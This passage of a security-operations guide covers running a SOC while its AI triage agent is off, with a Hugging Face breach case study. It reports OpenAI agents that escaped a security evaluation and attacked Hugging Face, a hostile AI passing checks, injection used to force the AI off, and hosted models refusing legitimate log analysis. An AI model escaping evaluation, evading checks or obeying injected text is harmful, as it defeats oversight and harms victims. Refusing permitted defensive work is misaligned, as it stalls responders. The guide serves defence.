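The starting date of the search matters as much as the ranking, because each extra day adds 1,800 closed alerts and 15 hours of ranked reading. The search should begin some days before the first appearance of the injected text or the first use of a stolen token from an unfamiliar machine. These events are better evidence of when the compromise began than the last day on which all the checks looked normal, because a hostile AI may have been passing them.

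### Choosing which 200 alerts to read

With the AI off, the analysts have time in their 33 hours a day to read only 200 of the 2,000 alerts, so someone has to decide in advance which ones they read. Otherwise, they will probably start with the newest or the easiest.

The illustrative organisation uses the severity that the detection rule assigned, because that doesn't depend on the AI. The counts are invented.

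| Alerts to read while the AI is off | Number a day |
| --- | --- |
| All high-severity alerts, including the 40 that the AI normally closes | 100 |
| Other protected kinds, such as stopped sensors and log tampering | 40 |
| Medium-severity alerts about the most important servers and accounts | 40 |
| A random selection of everything else | 20 |

The random selection tests whether the other rows miss something serious. The remaining 1,800 alerts stay open and unread, so that nobody later assumes they were checked. The second detection path continues as before, with its own 20 alerts a day.

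Even 200 may be too many. Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* says that one analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift. The company sells an AI product that does this work, so it has a reason to choose a low figure, and a full investigation takes longer than a quick closure. But at that rate, 33 hours would cover only 83 to 125 alerts, so the analysts should work down the table in order and expect not to finish it.

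Switching the AI off also frees the 16 hours a day that analysts spend reading the protected alerts it recommends closing and re-reviewing its closures. Analysts could use that time for the 210 hours of re-examination, but the work would take 13 days, which is too long when an intruder may still be inside. Signing a contract with an outside response firm before any incident is probably the most practical way to get more people.

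An attacker might want the AI switched off. If a crude injection attempt is enough to shut it down, he can leave 1,800 alerts a day unread without fooling the model. To guard against this, the team can remove only the AI's right to close the affected alert type when the evidence points to an outside text, and shut the AI down completely when someone has stolen its credentials or tampered with it. The agencies similarly recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some functions when others fail. An AI with a broken search tool might still group duplicate alerts. An AI that may be hostile shouldn't do even that, because a false grouping can hide an attack.

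### Keeping analysts in practice

These plans assume that analysts can still triage an alert by hand in ten minutes. Someone who has worked with the AI for two years may have forgotten where the device register is, and a recent recruit may never have used it. Analysts also learn what normal activity looks like on their network by doing the routine lookups that an AI takes over. Bono's phishing trial doesn't settle how serious this is, because it measured how analysts responded when shown a wrong verdict, not whether months of working with an AI made them worse at working without one.

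A team can measure the loss on its own staff. Suppose each of ten analysts spends two hours a month triaging 12 alerts without the AI, and two of the 12 are seeded tests. The team records the time per alert and the number of tests missed, starting before the AI arrives if possible. If the average time rises from ten minutes to 15, the 33 hours cover only 133 alerts instead of 200, and the team needs to cut its list. With 20 tests a month, the team will notice a large rise in missed attacks within a month or two, but will need longer to detect a small one.

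The practice adds little work, since most of the alerts are real ones that somebody had to read anyway. The daily re-review of closed alerts is also useful practice if it rotates among the analysts, since only those who do it benefit.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to change AI models in the middle of an incident, which shows what can go wrong when investigators rely on a model that someone else controls. Its own AI was not compromised, so the case doesn't show how a SOC copes with a hostile one.

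In July 2026, an attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker turned out to be a group of AI agents from OpenAI that had escaped from a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

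Hugging Face says its own AI issued the first alert about the intrusion. A language model sorts the company's security telemetry, and the combination of several signals revealed the attack. This is a good reason to bring a trustworthy AI back into service quickly after a shutdown.

The company's later technical report, as noze summarises it, is less flattering. Several tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority as they should have, and the signals were not connected while the attack was under way. Lee adds that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. The two accounts can both be true if the AI connected the signals late. The attacker's recorded actions began on 9 July and ended on 13 July, after the security team cut its network access, and 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions were on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face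 has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. An exercise that recorded only whether a safeguard detected the attack would have missed this weakness, so the controller also records when a person was told.

The team next needed to work out what the attacker had done. It sent the attack logs to commercial models over the internet. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the suppliers' safety systems, which couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

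The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the logs and the stolen credentials in them stayed inside the company. The model helped decode the attacker's traffic, and analysis agents rebuilt the timeline in hours instead of the days Hugging Face would have expected. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says the switch delayed the response, though it is unclear by how much. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

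### Depending on one supplier

A SOC can easily buy its triage agent, input filter and investigation assistant from one supplier, or from several that all use the same model. A single outage or change in safety policy could then stop all three. Governments can also cut off access. According to Hubbard, a US export directive in June 2026, later reversed, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

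Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model before an incident, and to make sure it is one they can run themselves. Lee thinks that asking a supplier to lift its restrictions is no substitute for a tested model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends trying the model on real malicious material beforehand. DeGrazia's *When Frontier Models Say No* recommends that investigators keep local models alongside hosted ones, though she says the hosted ones are usually the best available. She teaches a course on local models, which may give her a reason to favor them, but her advice is moderate and fits what happened at Hugging Face.

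A local model that accepts attack evidence may also follow instructions hidden in it, as one open model usually did in Shah's tests. Because the spare model will process text that an attacker wrote, it should run on an isolated machine with no credentials and no way to change anything.

The illustrative organisation could also use the spare to rank alerts while the primary AI is off. If the spare took a minute per alert, one machine could handle 1,440 a day, so two would cover all 2,000. Analysts would still read only 200, but the ranking might be a better way to choose them than severity labels. The spare is not permitted to close alerts, and the 100 high-severity alerts go to people whatever it recommends.

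Hardware for a spare model would be idle most of the time, and someone has to keep the model up to date. A small team might do better to ask its outside response firm which models it uses and whether it has tested them. Either way, the team should test the spare model every few months on the reference set and on evidence from old incidents, and count the wrong verdicts and refusals. The team can then block its main supplier's service for an afternoon to see whether the analysts can work with what is left.
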